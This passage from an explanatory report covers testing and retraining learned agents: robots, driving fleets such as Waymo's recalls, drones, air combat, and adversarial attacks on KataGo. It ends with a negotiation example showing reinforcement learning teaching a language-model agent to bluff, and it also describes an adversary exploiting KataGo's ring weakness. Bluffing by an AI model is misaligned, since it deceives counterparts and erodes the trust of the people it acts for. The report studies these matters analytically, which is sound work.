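where c is the ordinary cost and λ sets the degree of pessimism. The agent learns to avoid situations in which the predictions differ widely, such as a four-legged robot about to stumble. In simulated tests, eight versions were enough to keep the cost within budget.

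The guarantee comes from a bound on the real cost. Let D(s, a) be the largest distance between the real distribution of next states and the one that any version of the simulator predicts. If the penalty at every step is at least

γL/(1 − γ) · D(s, a),

then a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so in reality. L limits how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error per step can require a large penalty.

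Nobody can calculate D or L without data from the real system, which is why SPiDR uses λv in their place. A second theorem gives conditions under which v is a good substitute, with high probability:

- Reality is close to the mixture of all the simulator's versions, and so is each version.
- The states stay within a bounded range.
- The predictions never collapse to a single point, which would make v zero.

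Even then, λ has to be large enough, and some policy has to be able to meet the stricter budget.

A real counterpart could easily break the first condition. The theorem measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if reality can produce a next state that no version of the simulator can. A simulator with slightly wrong friction may meet the condition, but one in which drivers never reverse on a motorway fails it if real drivers sometimes do.

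As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots: a remote-controlled race car, in five trials, and a four-legged Unitree Go1, in ten. The car had to reach a goal among obstacles. The Go1 had to follow movement commands while limiting how often its joints moved too close to the end of their range. SPiDR kept both robots within their safety limits. Ordinary domain randomisation exceeded the limits on both, although it had met them in simulation. In a simulated version of the car task, domain randomisation stayed unsafe even when the researchers widened the range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

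The robots did not learn in the real world, but the researchers used real runs to choose λ. They started with a high value and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. The first run is safe if the starting value is high enough, and choosing that value requires knowing how good the simulator is. Neither robot interacted with another agent, so the results are evidence only about physics.

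Han and Feng (2026) object in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* that methods built around the worst case can be too conservative. Their agent starts cautiously and takes more risk as it learns about its real environment. They also prove that one fixed policy can't suit two environments that call for different actions in the same state. The two robots in the corridor are an example, since a robot that doesn't know which side its partner keeps to loses at least 1 point on average with one of the two kinds of partner. Adapting has limits too. A car may learn a lot about its brakes from a few hours of driving but very little about how the next driver will react in an emergency.

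### Adapting only perception

An agent that learned to drive in a simple simulated world may still know how to drive when it first receives real camera images, and only be unable to interpret them. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, therefore retrained the part that interprets images and left the part that plans alone. They worked in three stages:

1. A small network learned to drive by self-play over 25 billion steps, with exact information about the positions of other road users.
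2. A larger network learned to imitate the first one from simple images, in which cars are boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. It controlled every vehicle in the scene, so it practised with copies of itself.
3. The researchers paired real camera images with simple images of the same scenes. They froze the planning part and trained the perception part to produce the same internal signals from a real image as from its simple counterpart.

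The researchers tested the result on HUGSIM, a benchmark that reconstructs real scenes as realistic images and lets the agent drive through them. A version that outputs a single path scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. The score fell to 18.5 when the researchers didn't match the internal signals, and to 15.8 when the planning part was also free to change. Self-play therefore helped little on realistic images until perception was carefully aligned. A version that had practised alone among recorded traffic scored 30.1, so practising with copies added only 3.1 points of the 12.5-point gain over imitation.

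A stronger version of the self-play agent, which chooses among 64 possible paths, scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for its imitation-trained equivalent. But in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, it scored only 21.6, compared with 32.5. These scenes are the closest in the study to a rare, dangerous encounter. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained agent tended to drive fast and so happened to outrun its attackers, while the self-play agent gave way to them and often got stuck. Over the whole test, the self-play agent had the advantage of much slower collisions, at 1.95 metres per second on average compared with 5.27, but getting stuck in front of an attacker is still a failure.

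The agent processed real or reconstructed images without driving a real car, so the study tests sensing but not physics or interaction with real agents. The simple simulated world also had no debris, bad weather or unusual obstacles. Better perception alone won't teach the planner how to handle a mattress on the road if it never learned to.

### Training with delayed messages

Cars that share what they observe can avoid collisions that none of them could anticipate alone, provided the information is fresh. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies for such cars in simulation, then ran them on real one-tenth-scale cars without further training. The researchers measured delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds in the small cars' Wi-Fi messages but expected 50 to 200 milliseconds on real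 roads, so they also trained with longer, varying delays.

A separate program, the safety shield, checks each command before the car carries it out. If the command would bring the car too close to something, the shield replaces it with the nearest safe one, and it keeps a larger margin because the other cars' reported positions may be old. The table gives the number of collisions on a miniature three-lane highway:

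| System | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying delays in training, with shield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No delays in training | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No shield | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No communication | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomisation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The order is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many runs each number covers, so readers can't convert the counts to collision rates. The counts on a second, oval track were the same in every row. In simulated tests with a fixed delay, the full system had 2 collisions, a version trained without delays had 15, and one without the shield had 42, so most of the safety in that test came from the shield.

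The measured delay also understates how old the information was. The cars sent five messages a second, so just before a new message arrived, the previous one was more than 200 milliseconds old. A simulator that models only transmission time would miss the added wait between messages.

All the communicating cars belonged to one team and benefited from sending accurate information. The experiment shows that measured delays are worth including in training, but it doesn't test encounters with another agent that sends nothing or false information.

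### Counterparts with a gap of their own

Robot football was an early test of whether agents trained against each other in simulation could play in reality. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained small humanoid robots in simulation to play one-on-one football, partly by self-play, and ran the policy on real robots without further training. The robots walked, turned and got up after a fall much faster than they did with hand-written movements. These results mainly measured physical skill, and the opponents were robots of the same kind.

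Drone racing has since provided a more direct comparison. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compares two ways of training 32-gram drones, using the same simulator, randomisation and hardware for both. The baseline agent trained alone and earned reward for getting closer to the next gate. The competitive agents trained in pairs. Each earned 10 points for passing a gate while ahead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small penalties for crashes and violent turns.

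On a figure-eight track without obstacles, neither agent had a collision in simulation. In reality, the baseline's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.76 metres per second, and the competitive agent's by 0.43. The competitive agent also collided substantially less often and had substantially fewer crashes that ended its flight, though the paper shows these rates only in a chart, without figures. With obstacles on the track, only the competitive agent finished in the real world.

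The simulator predicted no failures for either agent, so its failure rates couldn't be used to tell which would transfer better. The researchers suspect that a rival acts as a kind of randomisation by pushing the agent into situations it would not meet alone. This is a reasonable guess, but the two agents also had different rewards, and the comparison of simulated and real speeds didn't include an agent with the competitive reward and no rival. Rewarding progress towards the gate may have caused part of the difference.

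The results against unfamiliar opponents were mixed. In simulation, the competitive agent won an average of 91% of its races across four track layouts. On the figure-eight track, it won all 50 races against the baseline but only 62% and 66% against two other agents, often because they collided with it or flew erratically. In real races on that track, three per pairing, it beat the baseline head to head, but its average win rate only equalled the baseline's because it drew all three races with an agent that had also trained by competing, but with a different reward.

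That opponent was weak and had transferred badly to the real world. Its odd flying led the competitive agent to crash twice when well ahead and once at the start, when both rushed for the same gate. Testing the competitive agent's own physics more thoroughly would not have predicted these crashes, because they came from the difference between how the opponent flew in simulation and in reality.

Each pairing also raced only three times, and an agent with a true win rate of just 37% would win all three races about 5% of the time. A motion-capture system gave each drone its own exact position and its rival's more than 100 times a second. A drone that had to find its opponent with a camera would face a larger gap between simulation and reality.

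### Air combat trials

Military programmes have tested simulation-trained agents on full-sized aircraft. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, agents flew fighters in simulated one-on-one combat at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entrant, which switched between policies specialised for different parts of a fight. The winning agent then beat an expert human pilot in 2020.

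Developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A, a modified F-16, and it controlled the aircraft on several flights against simulated opponents, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). In 2023, an AI-flown X-62A also flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA said the following year that safety pilots on board the X-62A had not needed to take over, but did not say who had won. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an agent from the company Helsing fly a Gripen E, with a safety pilot on board, in long-range combat exercises, including one against a real Gripen D.

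These flights are good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can fly a real fighter jet, but much weaker evidence that it can deal with a real enemy. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face non-cooperative adversaries. A crewed F-16 that follows agreed test rules is a real opponent, but its pilot is not trying to shoot anyone down. Without the number of engagements and their results, it is also impossible to compare the agent's performance in the air with its performance in simulation.

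The X-62A was also used in September 2024 to test Guardrails, a safety program that overrides commands that would take the aircraft past a safety limit. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a human pilot was flying, so this was not a test of a learned combat agent. With only 14 test points, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 19% (at 95% confidence).

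### Staged encounters and mixed tests

Most of these experiments test an agent on a demanding task that it performs all the time, such as racing or lane changes, so the agent and its developers have had plenty of practice at it. To test an agent in a rare encounter, researchers have to wait for one or create it.

In a staged encounter, people deliberately create a dangerous situation but limit the harm. A test driver can cut in front of the car at an agreed moment, or a machine can pull a soft dummy of a pedestrian into the road. The vehicle's brakes, sensors and timing are real, but the counterpart's behaviour is not quite real because it follows a script. A driver who knows what is coming won't freeze or swerve in panic. Safety also limits how close the vehicles may come. In the ACAS X test flights, for example, the scripted encounters always kept a safe separation.

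Mixed tests remove that limit by making some parts of the encounter virtual. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its own position, the vehicle's movement, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each part can be real or simulated, and common labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" don't specify which parts are real. In the Michigan tests by Feng and colleagues, a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars whose positions came from a computer. Those tests can show whether the simulated braking was wrong, but not whether the real sensors would miss a car or a real driver would react differently from the virtual one.

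| Experiment | Vehicle | Source of information | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Real car and four-legged robot | Motion capture for the car, on-board sensors for the robot | None |
| Rowe and colleagues | Simulated | Recorded or reconstructed camera images | Simulated |
| Smith and colleagues | Real small cars | On-board sensors and messages | Cars from the same team |
| Pasumarti and colleagues | Real drones | Motion capture | Real drones with other policies |
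| Feng and colleagues | Real car | Positions from a computer | Virtual cars |

No row in the table combines a full-sized vehicle, its own sensors and a counterpart that its developers didn't control. Research on the gap between simulation and reality also tends to focus on reducing it. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of driving tests, and 76% tried to do this. Almost all reported some kind of check, but only 61 measured more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A more realistic picture or a better tyre model doesn't prove that the simulator correctly predicts whether the car is safe.

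A direct way to check the verdicts is to run the same encounters in both worlds. Suppose engineers stage 100 encounters with a soft target and also simulate each one:

| | Safe in reality | Collision in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in simulation** | 80 | 3 |
| **Collision in simulation** | 5 | 12 |

The simulator was wrong about eight encounters, even though the overall collision rates are close, at 17% in simulation and 15% in reality. It missed three collisions that happened in reality, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, and predicted five that didn't, which they call false alarms. False alarms waste engineering time, but false confidence can put a dangerous agent on the road. Comparing simulation with reality is most informative when the test includes encounters that the agent often fails. There is little to compare if the agent succeeds every time in both, and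 the two drone agents had only successes in simulation.

### How many successes are enough

The rate of harm is the rate at which encounters occur multiplied by the probability that the agent fails in one. Staging removes the wait for encounters, so it can make a claim about rare harm affordable. Suppose an encounter happens once in a million hours and the acceptable rate of harm is one in 100 million. The agent may then fail in at most 1% of encounters. By the 3/n rule, showing this on the road would take about 300 million hours without harm. In staged encounters, it takes 299 successes in a row:

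| Successes in a row | Failure rate that the results exclude (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

If the agent fails once, the engineers need 473 trials in total to support the same 1% claim. If they repair the agent, they can't rerun only the failed encounter and still count the other results, because the repaired agent has a different policy.

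The calculation holds only if the staged encounters are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose 5% of real encounters are of a type that nobody thought to stage, and the agent fails in half of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 2.5%, two and a half times the limit, yet it could still pass all 299 trials. Running one script 299 times is even worse, because it tests only one encounter. To get a fair sample, the engineers would have to draw the starting positions and the counterpart's moves from an encounter model, and the result would be only as reliable as that model.

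## Retraining systems already in service

Staged tests cover only the encounters that engineers thought of. An agent in service meets others, and its developers then have to correct it while thousands of copies are in use. They normally follow these steps: detect a failure or near miss, rebuild it in simulation, create variations of it, fine-tune the agent on the variations, test the new version on old and new scenarios, release it gradually, and monitor the results.

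Waymo's driverless taxis have an unusually full public record of such repairs, because the company has described its methods and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo owns all of these cars and updates them itself, so a recall doesn't require a trip to the dealer. The filings describe the repairs as software updates or operating limits but don't show which ones involved training a network, so they are better evidence about the overall procedure than about fine-tuning.

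### Detecting and rebuilding a failure

In Texas, drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to two parts of the software. An older feature kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and the 20 August release changed how the software predicted other agents' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it on. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so the change to how the software modelled other agents broke a response that had worked.

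The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause.

Software now does most of the searching for rare instances of bad driving in millions of miles of driving data. The Waymo Critic looks for dangerous and illegal driving, as well as rough turns and uncomfortable braking, and Waymo's engineers handle the most complex cases. Waymo argues that without a critic, the driving software would be evaluating its own performance.

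A critic can fail by missing faults or by raising too many false alarms. Waymo's cars drive nearly four million miles a week. Suppose one mile in 100,000 contains a fault, and the critic catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags one mile in 1,000. Engineers would receive about 36 real faults a week among some 4,000 flags. Missed faults are harder to notice because they show up only when somebody else reports them. If the critic and the driving software both fail to recognise a row of cones, the critic will score a drive through a closed lane as normal.

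The engineers then rebuild the event in simulation and run the old software in it to see whether it fails again. If it doesn't, the simulation lacks a detail that contributed to the failure. A reconstruction of the school bus case that had the right positions but told the car exactly what the bus would do would never reproduce the fault, because the software's error was in predicting the bus's movements. Tools like the Waymo World Model can supply realistic sensor data for the scene, but the engineers still have to work out which details caused the failure.

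A single scene is also too little to train on, since the agent could learn to stop only for that bus on that street. Engineers vary the road, the weather and the other traffic. They also need scenes where the agent should drive on, such as when a bus has just folded its stop arm away. Without these, an agent may learn to stand still behind every bus, which is the seesaw problem again. This would show up as more long stops and blocked lanes, with no change in illegal passes.

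### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a skill that has no obvious connection to the repair. A network with two weights shows how. Suppose it scores whether the car should move out of a large vehicle's way, where +1 means move and −1 means stay. The score is w₁ for a vehicle with flashing lights, plus w₂ if it also has a stop arm out. A fire engine scores w₁, and a loading school bus scores w₁ + w₂. At the start, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, so both vehicles score +1 and the car moves for both.

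The engineers fine-tune the network on school buses alone to reduce the squared error (w₁ + w₂ + 1)². Both weights affect the bus's score equally, so each training step lowers them by the same amount, until w₁ reaches 0 and w₂ reaches −1. The bus now scores −1, as intended, but the fire engine's score has also fallen, from 1 to 0, because the two skills share a weight.

| Training | w₁ and w₂ | Fire engine (should be 1) | School bus (should be −1) |
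|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| School buses only | 0 and −1 | 0 | −1 |
| School buses, with a penalty for changing either weight | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| School buses, with a penalty for changing w₁ | 1 and −2 | 1 | −1 |
| School buses and fire engines | 1 and −2 | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows the simplest remedy, mixing old data into the new training. It works here because the fire engine's examples hold w₁ in place, so training fits the new data by changing w₂. In practice, developers can't replay all the old data, and because of the curse of rarity, a random sample of it will contain few emergencies, if any. Developers should therefore store the rare scenes separately and replay them at a higher rate than they occurred.

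Another remedy is to limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. In the table, a penalty of twice the squared change in each weight leaves both jobs half done. A penalty on w₁ alone works perfectly, because the fire engine's score depends only on that weight. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, applies this idea to large networks. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. The estimate is only approximate when millions of weights interact.

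Developers can also penalise changes in the agent's behaviour without directly restricting changes to its weights. The penalty is the same kind that SPACeR uses, but with the agent's own earlier policy as the reference. It must not apply to the scenes where the agent's behaviour needs correcting, because there it would discourage the correction.

### Testing the new version and releasing it

None of these remedies guarantees that the agent has kept its old skills, so developers also need a permanent set of test scenarios that every new version must pass. The set should include each past failure, variations on it, and ordinary scenes. Developers need to compare results scenario by scenario, because if the old and new versions each fail 10 scenarios out of 1,000, the update may have fixed ten faults and introduced ten others. The set also becomes less useful as developers tune the agent to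 pass it. If the failure rate falls on the set but not on the road, that is a sign this has happened. Keeping some scenarios hidden from the people who train the agent makes it less likely.

A gradual release limits the harm from failures that tests missed. Suppose a new version fails at one in 500 stopped school buses, and each car meets one such bus per school day. If 150 cars out of 3,000 get the new version, they will meet 1,500 buses in ten school days. That gives a 95% chance of at least one failure, and about three on average. A release to the whole fleet would cause about six failures on the first day. But a ten-day stage in July would reveal little, because the cars would meet almost no school buses. It is safer to end each stage after a set number of relevant encounters than after a set number of days.

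Releasing an update slowly also carries a risk when the update repairs a fault, because the cars still waiting for it keep the fault. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release its school bus fix ahead of the normal schedule, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 police citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. All 3,067 affected cars had the fix before Waymo filed the recall in December.

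### Whether the school bus repair worked

Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November that it said came after the update.

A failure can recur for a different reason, as one did on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Further training on school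 buses might have let the car identify the signals without asking for help, but the immediate mistake was the assistant's. A simulation that left out the remote assistant, or assumed the assistant always answered correctly, could not have reproduced this failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

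The repair clearly did not end the problem, but neither statement settles whether it reduced the rate of violations. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix was complete, so a much longer period afterwards could contain more violations even at a lower rate. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody catches the violation, which nobody outside the company did on 22 September. The number of violations per stopped school bus, before and after the fix, would be far more informative.

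### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. The car perceived the hazard but responded wrongly, so showing the network more pictures of floods would probably have helped little.

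Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. While it developed a permanent remedy, it used weather rules and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Restrictions like these are a sensible interim measure because a company can impose them in a day, as Waymo did. But they work only as well as the company can predict where the encounter will happen. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, which led Waymo to pause service there.

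The San Francisco pause, on 18 November, followed a different problem, in which cars stopped in or near the water and blocked intersections. The cars may have been overcorrecting, stopping in the wrong place where they once would have driven on, or the streets may have flooded around them. A good test set would check for both driving into deep water and blocking traffic, since a car that stops in the middle of a flooded junction avoids the first error but makes the second.

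The freeway case is the clearest example of a repair that did not hold. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) sets out how it began:

- On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
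- In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote help easier to get. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

From 1 October, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of these entries came on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions to keep them away from closures. Two days later, California barred the company from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway service throughout the United States and filed another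 recall, covering about 4,500 cars, before it had a remedy ready.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but the repeated failures are strong evidence that its loop of monitoring, simulation and repair had not covered the ways a lane can be closed. The company also says that a separate safety layer on board checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer did not stop these cars, and it can enforce a rule about closed lanes only if the car has detected that the lane is closed.

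The failures also came in clusters, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Human drivers make different mistakes at the same row of cones, but a fleet runs copies of one policy, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next may well do the same. For the same reason, a hundred cars safely passing one construction site is much weaker evidence of safety than a hundred cars safely passing a hundred different sites.

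Waymo's other recall in November concerned intersections where a person directs traffic, and the company finished updating the cars on 6 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. To reproduce this failure, a simulator would need to let objects block the car's view of the officer partway through the encounter.

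### What the crash record can show

The same fleet has a very good crash record. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives rates of 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%.

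The human figure includes a correction for crashes that drivers never report. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the correction at 32%. Without it, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American car insurers' research body, covered 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, it found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

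This record is compatible with the recalls. Neither the school bus fault nor the closed-lane entries caused a collision, so neither adds to the crash count. Waymo explains that the comparison also covers only surface streets, not freeways. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, has criticised such totals for playing down unusual cases.

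The comparison also cannot show how much simulation contributed, because the whole fleet had simulated training and its other advantages arrived at the same time. Waymo's cars differ from the average human-driven car in their sensors, maps, remote assistance and limits on where they drive, and they remove the risk of a drunk or sleeping driver. Other critics quoted by Infobae think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

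Isolating the effect of simulation would require running two versions of the software, one trained with simulation and one without, in identical cars on the same streets. If simulation reduced injury crashes by 20% from the present rate, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the fleet's current 50 million miles a quarter, that would take more than five years. The comparison would also be unethical if the developers had good reason to think one version was more dangerous. Testing both versions in staged encounters would be much quicker and would measure the effect on the rare encounters themselves.

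### Correcting the model of a human opponent

Robot table tennis provides cleaner evidence about one part of the loop, using real encounters to correct the simulated counterpart. Google researchers faced a circular problem in developing i-Sim2Real, published in 2022. To train a robot in simulation, they needed to know how people would hit the ball to it. But how people hit the ball depends on the robot they are playing, and nobody could play against this one until it had learned to play.

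The researchers began with a crude model of the human, little more than a range of positions and speeds for the incoming ball. The robot trained against this model in simulation and then rallied with a real person, with both trying to keep the ball going. The researchers updated the model using the person's shots, retrained the robot in simulation, and repeated the cycle. Each cycle improved both the robot's policy and the model of the human.

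Rallies with i-Sim2Real averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. The comparison robot had also trained in simulation and then practised with people, but its simulated human was never updated. For 80% of the players, rallies with i-Sim2Real were 70% to 175% longer than with the comparison robot. This is good evidence that updating the simulated human was worth the effort, though the players were cooperating, so they would have tried to hit balls that the robot could return.

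Google DeepMind's competitive table tennis robot, from 2024, had to cope with people who wanted to beat it. Its developers again alternated between simulated training and real play, and added the balls that defeated the robot to its next round of training. It won 45% of its matches against 29 people it had never played. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all the most advanced players. Good players noticed that it was particularly weak against backspin and used this against it. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley had a humanoid robot sustain a rally of 106 shots with a person.

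When a table tennis robot loses a point, its developers get another training example within seconds, without harming anyone. Encounters with school buses or freeway closures supply far fewer examples, and aircraft encounters fewer still. The table tennis results show that the retraining cycle works when encounters are plentiful. For rare encounters, developers have to get the same correction from near misses, staged tests, or ordinary encounters with the same agents.

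### Go programs and their attackers

Good table tennis players looked for the robot's weakness themselves. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an agent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The agent played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded only for winning. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat it.

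The adversary won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. Self-play had hardly ever produced such positions, because nothing in training led either copy of KataGo to try them, so the program had reached superhuman strength without learning to judge them.

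KataGo's developers responded as Waymo's might, by adding examples of the losing positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training a new adversary against each:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training the program and an adversary | 81% |
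| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against the known attacks, so a fixed test set of those attacks would have made the problem look solved. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The retrained programs had learned to recognise particular versions of the trap but not the general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger, which a human player can grasp from a few examples.

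These adversaries could play a frozen copy of their target an enormous number of times, which few real counterparts could do. Another driver meets a given version of a robotaxi only occasionally and doesn't want to crash into it. But a company that obtained a copy of a rival's agent, or could query it without limit, would be in much the same position as the Go researchers. Where this is possible, a fair test of a repair is to replay the old attacks and also train a new adversary against the repaired agent.

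### How one agent's update changes other agents' encounters

Repairing an agent also changes the environment of its counterparts. What they learned about its old policy may now be wrong, even though nothing else around them has changed.

Suppose a robotaxi gives way to 95% of the cars that pull out in front of it, and other drivers have come to rely on this. An update meant to reduce needless braking lowers the figure to 80%. Until the other drivers notice, the share of these manoeuvres that end in a conflict rises from 5% to 20%. The developers won't find this in replay simulation, or with counterparts modelled on recordings from before the update, because those drivers have learned nothing about the new version. It would show up after release as an increase in near misses that the other driver appears to have caused.

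Two updates that are each safe alone can also be dangerous together. Suppose cars from two companies meet at a one-lane bridge and both wait forever. Each company rebuilds the standoff in simulation and trains its car to go first after a two-second pause. Each tests its new version against the other company's current car, which still waits, so the new version passes. Then both companies release their updates, and the next time the cars meet, both pause for two seconds and drive onto the bridge.

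Aviation largely avoids this through its common specification, so engineers could simulate the TCAS reversal change knowing that every manufacturer would implement it the same way. Companies without a common specification could announce their updates, release them at different times, or let each other test a version before it enters service. Any of these steps would have revealed the problem at the bridge, but each requires a company to tell a competitor how its agent will behave.

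## Preparing language-model agents for crises and negotiations

A language model becomes an agent when a program carries out some of the model's text as commands, for example to send an email or pay an invoice. Its simulator consists mostly of text and imitation tools, such as a mailbox, a bank account or a shared code repository. The counterparts are usually other language models with their own instructions. Harm may come from a threat that provokes retaliation, a promise the agent's owner can't keep, or a payment nobody can reverse.

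The Markov game still describes such an encounter. The state contains everything the agents have written, plus the facts only one of them knows, and each message is an action. But nothing like friction or braking distance limits what the counterpart can do next, so the realism of the simulation depends almost entirely on how the other models behave.

### A negotiation in which bluffing pays

Suppose a power cut leaves a company short of computing capacity, and its agent has to buy a day's worth from another company's agent. The capacity is worth either $100,000 or $60,000 to the buyer, and supplying it costs the seller either $40,000 or $80,000. All four combinations are equally likely, and each agent knows only its own figure. One training episode goes as follows:

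1. The program draws the two figures and writes each into one agent's private instructions.
2. The agents exchange messages, in which they can claim anything.
3. One agent makes a binding offer by issuing a command, and the other accepts or refuses.
4. The program transfers the money and gives each agent its profit as a reward, or zero if there is no deal.

To keep the calculation short, let each agent state one figure. They trade halfway between the two figures if the buyer's is higher, and otherwise don't trade. An honest agent states its true figure, while a bluffing buyer always claims $60,000 and a bluffing seller always claims $80,000. The table gives the average profits in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first:

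| | Seller is honest | Seller bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 12.5 and 12.5 | 5 and 15 |
| **Buyer bluffs** | 15 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

Two honest agents complete every trade that would benefit both. A buyer that meets an honest seller can earn more by bluffing, but two bluffers never trade. The game has one equilibrium in which only the buyer bluffs and another in which only the seller does. As with the two aircraft, agents that have learned different equilibria can fail when paired, here because both bluff and no trade happens.

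Reinforcement learning can easily teach an agent to bluff. Suppose the developer runs the same negotiation four times, and the buyer makes 50, 30, 30 and 10. The average is 30, so training makes the messages in the first run more likely and those in the last run less likely. If the buyer made 50 by lying about its figure, it learns to lie, because the reward doesn't measure honesty.

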